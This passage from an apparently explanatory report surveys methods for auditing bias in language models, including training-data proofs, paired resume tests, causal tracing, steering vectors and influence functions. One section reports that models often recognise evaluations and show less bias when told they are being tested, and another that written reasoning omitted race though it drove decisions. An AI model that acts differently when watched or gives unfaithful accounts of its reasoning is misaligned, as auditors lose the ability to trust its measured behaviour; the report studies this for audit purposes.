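| Ten languages, using Wikipedia samples to estimate a mixture of web text | 12 | 1.7 |

The method works best when the categories contain very different combinations of letters and the auditor's samples resemble the hidden data. It estimated that 39 percent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, up from 3.2 percent for GPT-3.5's, and that 1.4 percent was Hindi. If GPT-4o performed worse for Hindi speakers, a shortage of Hindi text would be a reasonable first explanation to test.

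For most other biases, the categories are too similar or too rare to measure from the merge list. Dodge and colleagues estimated that African American English made up only 0.07 percent of C4, and an error of 1.3 points would be far larger than that share. Articles about male and female engineers contain nearly the same combinations of letters, so the merge list could hardly show how many there were of each.

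The tokenizer may also have been trained on different data than the model. Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1 percent of the data for the first LLaMA tokenizer, but Meta reported only 4.5 percent for the model's training data. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. OLMo was trained on the Dolma dataset, but its tokenizer came from an older model, GPT-NeoX, and reflects a different dataset, the Pile. A tokenizer made before pre-training also wouldn't reveal which sample conversations a developer used in post-training.

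### Proving which data a developer used

A developer willing to cooperate could show an auditor its data, but the auditor would need to know that these were the real data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a set of checks for this, which they call proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent:

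- Models are briefly more familiar with text they have just read. The verifier samples about 1 percent of the declared data and checks that the loss on each part drops at the next checkpoint.
- The developer must use a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data changes both, so the developer can't easily invent a matching dataset afterwards.
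- The verifier looks for suspicious jumps between checkpoints and repeats the training for those stretches.

The first two checks take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, and repeating any stretches of training takes more. In trials on a small GPT-2 model, retraining exposed a developer who had secretly added 5 percent computer code to one segment of the data.

A dishonest developer could still hide a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or make small edits directly to the weights. The checks also don't work for reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training to reward preferred answers. Post-training lowered the share of women engineers in pipeline C, so the cause could lie entirely in a stage the proof does not cover.

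The verifier must also be able to see the developer's data and weights. Later proposals try to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to an authorised dataset while keeping both the dataset and the model secret, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning. A bias auditor would learn from such a proof alone only that someone had approved the data. The proof would be far more useful if an independent auditor had first measured how the dataset portrayed different groups, because the public could then trust that those measurements described the data the model had learned from. This is uncertain for most of the corpora researchers have audited so far.

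### Why presence does not establish cause

Even if an auditor proved that GPT-4o mini had trained on a website that portrays working women as younger than men, that wouldn't show that the site contributed to the model's age gap. The model might have produced the same gap without that site, since Guilbeault and colleagues found the pattern across images, videos and other language models. Post-training might also have introduced or widened the gap. To show that the site mattered, someone would have to estimate what the model would have done without it.

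Banaei and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the OLMo 2 experiment, but they measured how predictable documents became, not how the model described people. Researchers could use the same design to insert stereotyped documents into the training data and compare the resumes that the two models write. They would need a fully open model and enough computing power to repeat part of its training.

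Proof that a dataset was absent can be more informative. If a biased model never trained on a suspected website, it can't have learned the bias directly from that site, although it may have learned it from pages that copied or discussed the site. Membership inference is too weak to show that a site was absent. A proof of training data could come much closer, provided the developer had not hidden the site among a few small additions.

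## What can output tests and internal inspection show about bias?

An auditor can examine a model for bias without any of its training data. Anyone who can query the model can measure whether it treats groups differently. An auditor who also has the weights can look for the parts of the network that produce the difference.

### Paired tests

The standard output audit is a paired test. The auditor takes one input, such as a resume, and makes two copies that differ only in a detail that signals a group, usually a name or a pronoun. The auditor then compares the model's answers over many such pairs:

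gap = interview rate for group A − interview rate for group B

Suppose a model recommends interviewing 62 of 100 applicants with typically Black names, but only 55 when the same 100 resumes carry typically white names. The applicants' qualifications can't explain the gap of 7 percentage points, because only the names differ. This makes the result much easier to interpret than the scores that GPT-4o mini gave to resumes it had written itself. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the same design to test whether human employers favored applicants with names like Emily and Greg over applicants with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

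Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran paired tests on models that screen job applicants. They changed the names on real resumes from people in information technology to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. These instructions seemed to work, since the gap between Black and white applicants was about 2 points or less in the four open-weight models.

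The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in one of the open-weight models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with an older Claude model.

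Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. This is not what we would expect if models simply copied web text, since Thaler and colleagues found male terms more often than female ones beside most occupations in Dolma. Post-training may have overcorrected an earlier bias, or the instructions not to discriminate may have pushed the models too far. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, so they deleted it and ran the test again on the commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size, which ruled out that explanation. They could test it because anyone can edit a prompt, but testing an explanation about GPT-4o's training would require access that only OpenAI can give.

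These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have larger or smaller gaps. The more lasting finding is that a model can pass a simple test but fail a slightly more realistic one.

### What output tests can miss

Arbitrary choices in a test's wording can change the result. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) describes ten interchangeable ways to display the answer choices in a fairness question, and argues that choosing any of them makes the score partly arbitrary. It proposes leaving the choices out and having the model give its reasons before its answer, which makes scores easier to compare across models. But Karvonen and Marks found that asking for reasons first could remove a gap completely, so a test in this format might miss discrimination that occurs when an employer's software asks only for a yes or no.

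Details that the auditor didn't think to vary can also reveal group membership. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying information from the resumes and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown and Emory), matched roughly for region and academic standing. The open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Hiding applicants' names would not have prevented this bias.

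A college also signals prestige and subject strengths, so the output test alone couldn't show that the models were responding to race. The study's best evidence came from neutralising the models' internal signal for race, which the researchers had derived from unrelated text. This removed most of the gap.

Reading a model's explanations doesn't help much either. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a second model to check the written reasoning of commercial models in settings where interview rates clearly differed between groups. They found no mention of race or gender, even in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 resumes where changing the group had reversed its decision. An auditor who read only the explanations would have concluded that every decision rested on skills and experience.

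There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study a system's parts separately. For example, a commercial chatbot may have a filter that blocks or rewrites some answers. If the filter hides a bias in the model, the paired test will show no gap, but the bias will reappear in any product that uses the same model without the filter.

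Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often can, though a prompt that reveals this ability in one model may do little better than chance on another. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that, in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals connected signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

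*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. Bias here meant a model's own values quietly shaping its answers, so the effect may differ for bias in how models treat groups. Most of the models also gave little sign of suspecting a test when the prompt didn't mention one. But if the effect carries over to fairness audits, a model that recognises one will look fairer than it is in use. Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts may have produced larger gaps partly because they looked less like a test, although their experiment can't separate this from the effect of the added details. Checking models in ordinary use may also be difficult, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems possible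 to monitor are weakening.

### Causal tracing

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for the parts of the network that carry a bias. Most language models process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the state of one token at a time.

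Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were early to use this kind of access to study gender bias. They borrowed a method for separating a cause's direct and indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated the parts of a network like the aspirin, as intermediate steps through which an input can affect the output.

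In one example, the researchers gave the model the opening "The nurse said that", and it assigned a probability of 22.4 percent to "she" and 3.1 percent to "he". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities changed to 2.4 percent for "she" and 31.5 percent for "he". They then went back to "nurse" but set one component of the network to the value it would have had for "man". If the probabilities shifted far towards "he", that component carried much of the information about gender.

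Vig and colleagues tested the attention heads of GPT-2 small on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 of the 144 heads affected the model's bias as much as changing all of them. Many of the other heads slightly reduced the bias.

They also ran the test on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. On the sentences about occupations, the overall effect of changing the word was 0.12, compared with 112.28 in the trained model. The bias therefore came from training, not from the network's design alone. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the training corpus from that of the learning procedure. In the trained models, the effect tended to be larger for occupations that people had rated as more strongly gendered (correlations of 0.35 to 0.45). This is consistent with the corpus being a source of the bias, but it doesn't show how much the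 procedure added.

Later researchers developed a version called causal tracing, which uses random noise instead of a replacement word. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, applied it to sentences such as "The nurse is crying because". They measured bias as the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, ignoring its sign, and ran the model three times:

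1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the numbers that represent the words, so the model loses much of the information that the sentence is about a nurse. The bias usually shrinks.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one internal state back to its clean value, then let the model finish its calculation.

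If restoring a state brings back much of the bias, that state is part of the route from "nurse" to "she". Researchers often express the result as a share of the bias that the noise removed:

normalised indirect effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the bias is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the restored run. The effect is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, so restoring this one state recovers three-quarters of the lost bias. The formula isn't specific to bias, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to study how models count the letters in a word. Cai and colleagues reported only the numerator, averaged over 1,000 sentences.

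Several states along the same route can each score 0.75, because restoring an early state also repairs the later states that depend on it. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the bias is stored in one place. The score is also unstable when the noise barely changes the bias, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Cai and colleagues found two important sites in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older open-weight models. These were the early-layer MLPs at the last token of the occupation and the late-layer attention components at the last word of the sentence. The researchers propose that the early MLPs associate "nurse" with a gender, and the late attention components carry that gender to the position where the model predicts a pronoun. When they repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs in their corrupted state, the early layers lost their effect, which is consistent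 with this explanation. *BiasEdit* (2025) also reports that MLPs in the lower layers matter most for both gender and race bias in GPT2-medium.

These sites are approximate. Restoring a single MLP had so little effect that Cai and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. Vig and colleagues found the most important attention heads in the middle layers, while Cai and colleagues found them in layers near the top. The two teams used different sentences and disturbed them in different ways, and either difference could explain the disagreement. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that such choices can lead to different findings. It recommends replacing words, as Vig and colleagues did, because some evidence suggests that certain other methods put a model into a state it would never reach with real text.

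A trace can still help with a repair. Cai and colleagues edited the weights of the early MLPs to remove the gender associations these layers added to occupations. This reduced the bias more than two other methods did, and they report that it preserved the models' performance on seven tests of knowledge. The result is good evidence that the early MLPs contribute to the bias, but it doesn't show whether the models learned the association from novels, news articles or other text.

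### Auditing with steering vectors

Causal tracing works best on short sentences where one word triggers the bias, but a loan application has dozens of details, several of which may hint at the applicant's sex. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes a method that suits such cases better. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal states that stands for a concept. The auditor removes any mention of sex from the application, uses the vector to shift the model's internal state towards "feminine" or "masculine", and checks whether the decision changes.

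To find the gender direction, Cyberey and colleagues gave each model sentences full of gendered language and compared its internal states for the ones it associated with women and with men. For race, they used texts in African American English and in mainstream white English. They then changed the model's state h for each test case as follows:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the steering vector and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. ρ measures how far the state already lies along that direction, so subtracting ρv̂ makes the state neutral. The auditor then sets λ anywhere from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of a line through the results, which is how much the model's answer changes when λ rises by 1.

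The researchers built four tasks in which models judged defendants from a sample of their speech, rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks, decided on university admissions, and answered medical exam questions about patients. They tested three general open-weight models on every task and added specialised models for law, finance and medicine. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

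In admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than one point under both steering and ordinary paired tests. This is reassuring, because a method that found bias everywhere would be useless. The credit and judicial tasks gave very different results. In the table, a positive score means the model rated women as bad risks more often than men, or convicted Black defendants more often than white ones.

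| Task and model | Output test, group stated | Output test, group implied | Steering | Steering, vector from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, Llama 3.1 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Credit, Ministral | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Credit, Qwen 2.5 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Credit, Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |
| Conviction, Llama 3.1 | −14.44 | −1.41 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
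| Conviction, Ministral | −7.78 | −0.29 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Conviction, Qwen 2.5 | −6.35 | −1.88 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Conviction, Saul | −14.70 | 2.91 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

On the credit task, stating the applicant's sex changed Llama's ratings by only 0.69 points, while steering gave a score of 5.11, in favour of women. To check that the larger figure reflected a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues ran another output test. They replaced the applicant's stated sex with a first name, using American birth records to find the share of people with each name who were girls. With the names most strongly associated with one sex, the gap in Llama's ratings was 4.26 points, close to the steering score. For the finance model, Fin-Llama3, the name test gave the opposite result to the first output test and agreed with steering.

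This check is fairly convincing for those two models. For Qwen, steering found no more than the simplest output test had. Llama's gap fell to 1.26 points when the researchers included slightly less one-sided names, so the steering score describes an extreme case better than a typical applicant. The two scores are also on slightly different scales, because an output test compares two groups, while the steering score measures the change from neutral to one extreme. Testing with names revealed the bias through outputs alone, but steering was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to look for it. An auditor who could only query the model would have had to guess that there was something to find.

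The judicial task is harder to interpret because different tests found biases in opposite directions. Cyberey and colleagues' main output test, which implied race through dialect, found gaps of less than 3 points, while steering towards "Black" raised conviction rates in every model. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. In the three general models, these gaps were larger than any that steering found. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that output tests missed a bias in this task.

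One possible explanation is that post-training taught the models to be lenient when a prompt mentions race, without removing a harsher response to other signs of race. Another, suggested by Cyberey and colleagues, is that the race vector may represent something other than what an auditor means by race, because the models often associated a sentence with a different group than the one in the dataset's label. They checked steering against outputs only for credit, so nobody knows which explanation is right.

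Steering gave a more consistent direction of bias than the output tests. When a bias was substantial, vectors from two different sets of texts always showed it in the same direction, although Saul's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second vector, which came from a different layer. Steering also had little effect on the rest of the credit decision. It changed the influence of details such as credit history by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

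Auditors would need a company's cooperation to run this test on a closed model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors could run any analysis on the model through the company's systems but could not copy the weights. Companies may resist even this arrangement. They report that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

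### Correcting a bias without knowing its source

The same kind of access allows a repair. After their instructions against discrimination had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise race and gender inside the open-weight models. They took a set of invented decision scenarios by other researchers, averaged each model's internal states for Black and for white people, and used the difference between the averages as the direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a resume, their software adjusted every internal state v:

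v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v·u is how far the state v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white applicants average 4 along the race direction and Black applicants average −2, the midpoint is 1. The software sets every applicant's value along that direction to 1 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

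The correction reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It worked on real resumes even though the directions came from invented scenarios, and it worked when the only clue to the applicant's race was a college. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

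This is the best evidence so far that a company can fix a bias without finding its source. Karvonen and Marks corrected these gaps without knowing anything about how the training data had contributed to them. However, they needed the model's weights and had to decide in advance which groups to protect. They tested only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), so an employer using their correction could still have a model that treats older women unfairly. In earlier work that they cite, Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, and their correction carried over poorly to other prompts.

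The correction provides even less evidence than a causal trace about how the bias works, because the software applies it to every token in every layer. It shows that the models' decisions depended on these directions, but not at which tokens or layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

Steering and correction both start from a concept the auditor has already chosen, but sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal concepts nobody thought to test. A model packs many concepts into the same numbers, so a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by expanding an internal state into a much longer list of features, allowing only a few to be active at once, and learning to rebuild the original state from them. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing.

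In *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), Mahran and Simbeck applied the method to a model whose training data they knew completely. They trained a small eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. The corpus had about 7.6 million tokens, which is tiny by modern standards. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder that turned each state of 896 numbers into between 2,688 and 4,480 features and kept the 50 most active.

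To label the features, they wrote 665 short prompts and marked each with one or more of eleven concepts, such as marriage, wealth, duty and class. "His wife", for example, counted as marriage, female and male. They then recorded which features became active for each concept. Across the eight layers, 523 features were selective enough to label.

Some of the results fit the novels well. Features for gender, family and marriage overlapped throughout the model, and in the last layer marriage was closely linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love. Features for men tended to respond to men alone, while features for women usually responded to other concepts too. Mahran and Simbeck speculate that this is because the novels tell their stories from women's point of view and describe men from outside.

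The labels are weak. Mahran and Simbeck scored each feature by average precision, which is 1 if the feature responds more strongly to every prompt with the concept than to any prompt without it. The highest score was 0.74, for a feature representing men, but the average in each layer was only between 0.22 and 0.27. Features in deeper layers were also more likely to mix concepts. And every label had to come from the list of eleven, so a feature that responded to religion could be labeled as duty.

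Features can also miss a concept. The researchers chose these authors partly for their interest in class, yet class was at the edge of the concept network, and only one feature had scandal as its main label. They think short prompts may capture such broad ideas badly. The small model may also never have learned them, or the autoencoders may have lost them, since the rebuilt states differed noticeably from the originals. An auditor who found no feature for a stereotype therefore could not conclude that the model lacked it.

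Larger models have similar problems. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues saw the feature for planted habits respond to chemistry terms as well. Such features are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for certifying that a model is fair.

### A place in the network and a source in the data

All of these internal methods look for a bias within the network, but they may not reveal where it came from, because different training histories can lead to similar weights. Suppose an auditor traces the shortage of women engineers in the invented pipelines A and C, where one model copied a skewed corpus and the other acquired its skew in post-training. Both models might have an early MLP that links "engineer" with men, and steering both towards "feminine" might change their texts by the same amount.

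Auditors can learn more about a bias's origin from internal evidence when they have something to compare it with. If the company running pipeline C also provided its pre-trained checkpoint, the auditor could run the same trace on both models and see whether the link grew stronger during post-training. If it provided the corpus, the auditor could look for documents that activate the same features.

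Even with a complete corpus, finding the source of a bias requires an experiment. Mahran and Simbeck knew every word their model had learned from, but they compared its features with what literary scholars say about the novels, which can't show that particular books produced a particular link. They could have retrained the model without Austen's six novels and checked whether it still linked marriage to wealth, which would take little compute with a model this small.

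## Can a biased output be traced to particular training documents?

Retraining Mahran and Simbeck's model without Austen's novels would directly measure what those novels contributed. A developer can't repeat that for each of the billions of documents used to train a chatbot, so researchers have developed methods, called training data attribution, that estimate the result without retraining. These methods can often find a small set of distinctive documents that changed a model, but they are much worse at tracing a stereotype that millions of documents each reinforce a little.

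### What attribution calculates

Zhang and colleagues, who write a trained model as f = A(S, φ), define attribution as a function of three inputs:

scores = τ(z, S, f)

Here z is the output to explain, S is the training set and f is the trained model. The function scores each document in S by how much it contributed to z.

A bias auditor has to choose z carefully, because a bias is a difference across many outputs. If GPT-4o mini writes a resume for a 34-year-old woman, that resume alone can't show a bias. The auditor needs a number that measures the difference, such as how much more probable "she" is than "he" after "The nurse said that". For the resumes, it could be the difference between the graduation years the model is likely to give women and men.

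Ideally, the auditor would then delete one document, retrain the model and see how much the number changed:

contribution of d = result with d − result without d

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call this comparison the gold standard, but it takes a full training run for every document. One run may not be enough, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of a single document.

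### The influence-function shortcut

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. They come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Instead of deleting a document, a researcher calculates what would happen if it counted slightly more or less in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula, which follows from four steps:

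1. A fully trained model sits at the lowest point of its average loss. Each document still has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise that document's loss fastest, but the gradients of all the documents cancel out.
2. The researcher makes document d count slightly more, by an amount ε. The other gradients no longer fully cancel its gradient, g, so the model's weights shift in the direction that lowers the loss on d.
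3. The shift makes the model worse on the rest of the data, which pulls the weights back. The strength of this pull depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The Hessian, H, is a table that records this curvature for every pair of weights. The weights settle where the two forces balance, after a shift of −εH⁻¹g.
4. Multiplying the shift by ∇f, the gradient of the output, gives the change in the output.

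Deleting one of N documents is roughly the same as setting ε to −1/N, so

predicted change = (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹g

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, makes the predicted shift small where the loss curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has only one weight, p, its estimate of how often "nurse" goes with "she". It learns from ten sentences, eight with "she" and two with "he". Training sets p to 0.8, the share in the data. The loss on a "she" sentence is −log p, which has a gradient of −1/0.8 = −1.25 at that point. The average loss has a curvature of 6.25 there. Because the output is p itself, ∇f is 1, and the predicted effect of deleting one "she" sentence is

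(1/10) × (−1.25 / 6.25) = −0.02

Retraining on the other nine sentences gives 7/9, or about 0.778, so the true change is −0.022. The shortcut comes close without any retraining.

### When many documents share a bias

The shortcut does much worse when the auditor wants to know what all the "she" sentences did together.

| "She" sentences removed | Estimate after retraining | True change | Sum of the predictions |
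|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.778 | −0.022 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.667 | −0.133 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

Removing all eight sentences changes the estimate by −0.8, but the eight predictions add up to only −0.16. Each prediction is for removing one sentence while keeping the other nine. Once seven sentences are gone, removing another has a much larger effect.

The error comes from scoring documents one at a time, so a more accurate shortcut would not fix it. Retraining ten times, leaving out a different sentence each time, gives the exact effect of every sentence. But the exact effects of the eight "she" sentences still add up to only about −0.18.

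In a larger corpus, individual scores also become tiny. If the model learned from a million sentences in the same proportions, deleting one "she" sentence would lower the estimate by about 0.0000002. All 800,000 "she" sentences would get the same score, so none would stand out in a ranking, even though together they are the only reason the estimate is above zero. An auditor might find nothing important at the top of the list and wrongly conclude that the data did not cause the bias.

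Adding up scores works for a small part of a corpus. Removing 10,000 sentences containing "she" from the million would lower the estimate by 0.00202, close to the summed prediction of 0.002. For larger parts, researchers can retrain on different mixtures of data instead.

Berdoz and colleagues found signs that a writing style is spread over many documents too. They trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. They then briefly trained each model towards and away from a sentence it had generated, and ranked the training passages by how much their loss changed. To test the ranking, they trained the original model for one more step on the top passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed.

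For the Wikipedia model, the top passage changed the probability by 134 percent on average, while the top 20 together changed it by 77 percent. For the literary model, the top passage changed it by 98 percent and the top 20 by 471 percent. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that stylistic influence is usually spread across many passages. A habit of making women younger in resumes is probably more like a style than a fact about Paris, so the literary result is more relevant to bias.

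### Tracing bias in word embeddings

One of the first attempts to trace group bias to training documents used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) trained embeddings on 20 years of New York Times articles and on a simplified version of Wikipedia. They measured bias with a standard test of whether science words are closer to male words and arts words closer to female ones. They adapted influence functions to estimate how deleting each article would change the measured bias.

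To check the estimates, they deleted articles and retrained the model. The effect of one article was too small to distinguish from chance differences between training runs, so they deleted sets of articles and averaged the results over several runs. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 for both corpora and for two kinds of bias.

Most articles had almost no effect on the bias, but a few had a large effect. Deleting the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1 percent of the New York Times corpus, reduced the bias score from 1.35 to 0.11. This was true even in embeddings made with a different algorithm from the one used to choose the articles. In the original embeddings, deleting just 0.07 percent of the articles reversed the bias.

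Part of this effect comes from the test, so the results may overstate how much of the bias came from a small number of articles. The test averages over a few words, and the embeddings of rare ones, such as "hers" and "astronomy", change easily when a handful of articles are removed. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the most influential articles contained one of these two words, and warn that someone could manipulate the test this way.

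Deleting documents can also cancel a bias without revealing its source. In the ten-sentence example, deleting six "she" sentences lowers the estimate to 0.5, but those six are no more responsible for the original 0.8 than the two "she" sentences that remain.

Influence functions found articles that simpler searches would have missed. Some of the most influential ones contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. Deleting the ten Wikipedia articles that influence functions ranked highest reduced the bias by 40 percent, compared with 4 percent when Brunet and colleagues chose ten by counting which words appeared together. A reader could also see why most of the top-ranked New York Times articles affected the bias. Obituaries of male scientists increased it, and an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced it.

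*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends the approach to tests unrelated to a model's training task, as bias tests usually are. It uses the resulting scores to choose training examples, then changes the bias of word embeddings by training them further on those examples.

### TracIn and the course of training

Influence functions are much harder to use on a language model. For a model with a billion weights, the full Hessian would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has minimized the loss, which is rarely true of a large network.

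TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the model through its training. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *dattri-LLM*, it belongs to a family of methods based on training dynamics, because it adds up products of gradients over a series of checkpoints:

TracIn(d, z) = Σ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(d) · ∇Lₜ(z)

Here d is a training document, z is the output, t is a checkpoint, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that improved the model on d also improved it on z, so d gets a positive score.

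In the one-number model, suppose a saved checkpoint has an estimate of 0.5 and z is a new sentence with "she". Each "she" sentence in the training set has a gradient of −2, as does z, so the product of the two gradients is 4. Each "he" sentence has a gradient of 2, so its product with z's gradient is −4. TracIn correctly separates the sentences that pushed the model towards "she" from those that pushed it away. But it gives all eight "she" sentences the same score, so it can't single out a source for the bias either.

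The software in *dattri-LLM* can run several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end graphics processors. Each of its speed tests scored only 512 training passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A pre-training corpus can be more than ten million times larger, so scoring all of it would still take a great deal of computation.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues looked for errors in methods that follow training. These methods generally assume that each training step follows the gradient directly, but most developers use AdamW, an algorithm that adjusts the step for each weight according to its past gradients. Deng and colleagues removed examples from individual training steps, let training continue, and compared the real effects with the predictions of a standard formula and of a new one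 designed for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the formula put the examples in exactly the right order.

| Model | Learning rate | Standard formula | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The new formula roughly doubled the correlation, but its predictions still got worse as the learning rate rose. They also got worse as more training steps followed the example, because small errors accumulate. Documents from early in a long pre-training run should therefore be the hardest to score. Deng and colleagues tested a more detailed formula than TracIn's, so these figures don't apply directly to TracIn, but TracIn makes the same assumption about training steps.

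### Finding planted examples

Most tests of attribution on language models use fine-tuning, where the training sets are small enough to score in full. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared a range of methods on three tasks, including one they call toxicity and bias filtering. For this task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, trained models on the mixture, and had each method rank the training examples by their influence on other unsafe text. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores less than 0.01.

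A harder version added conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. These resemble the unsafe examples but train a model to refuse. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and for two safety classifiers, which label examples as safe or unsafe from their text.

| Method | What it uses | Harmless conversations only | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | Adjusted gradients | 0.627 | 0.372 |
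| Gradient similarity | Gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Representation similarity | The model's internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard | A safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | A safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Representation similarity, which Jiao and colleagues included as a simple baseline, did better than both gradient methods. But all three methods ranked many of the refusals as unsafe, and their scores fell sharply, while the classifiers were hardly affected. Something similar could happen with stereotypes, since an article that quotes a sexist claim to rebut it has much in common with one that endorses it.

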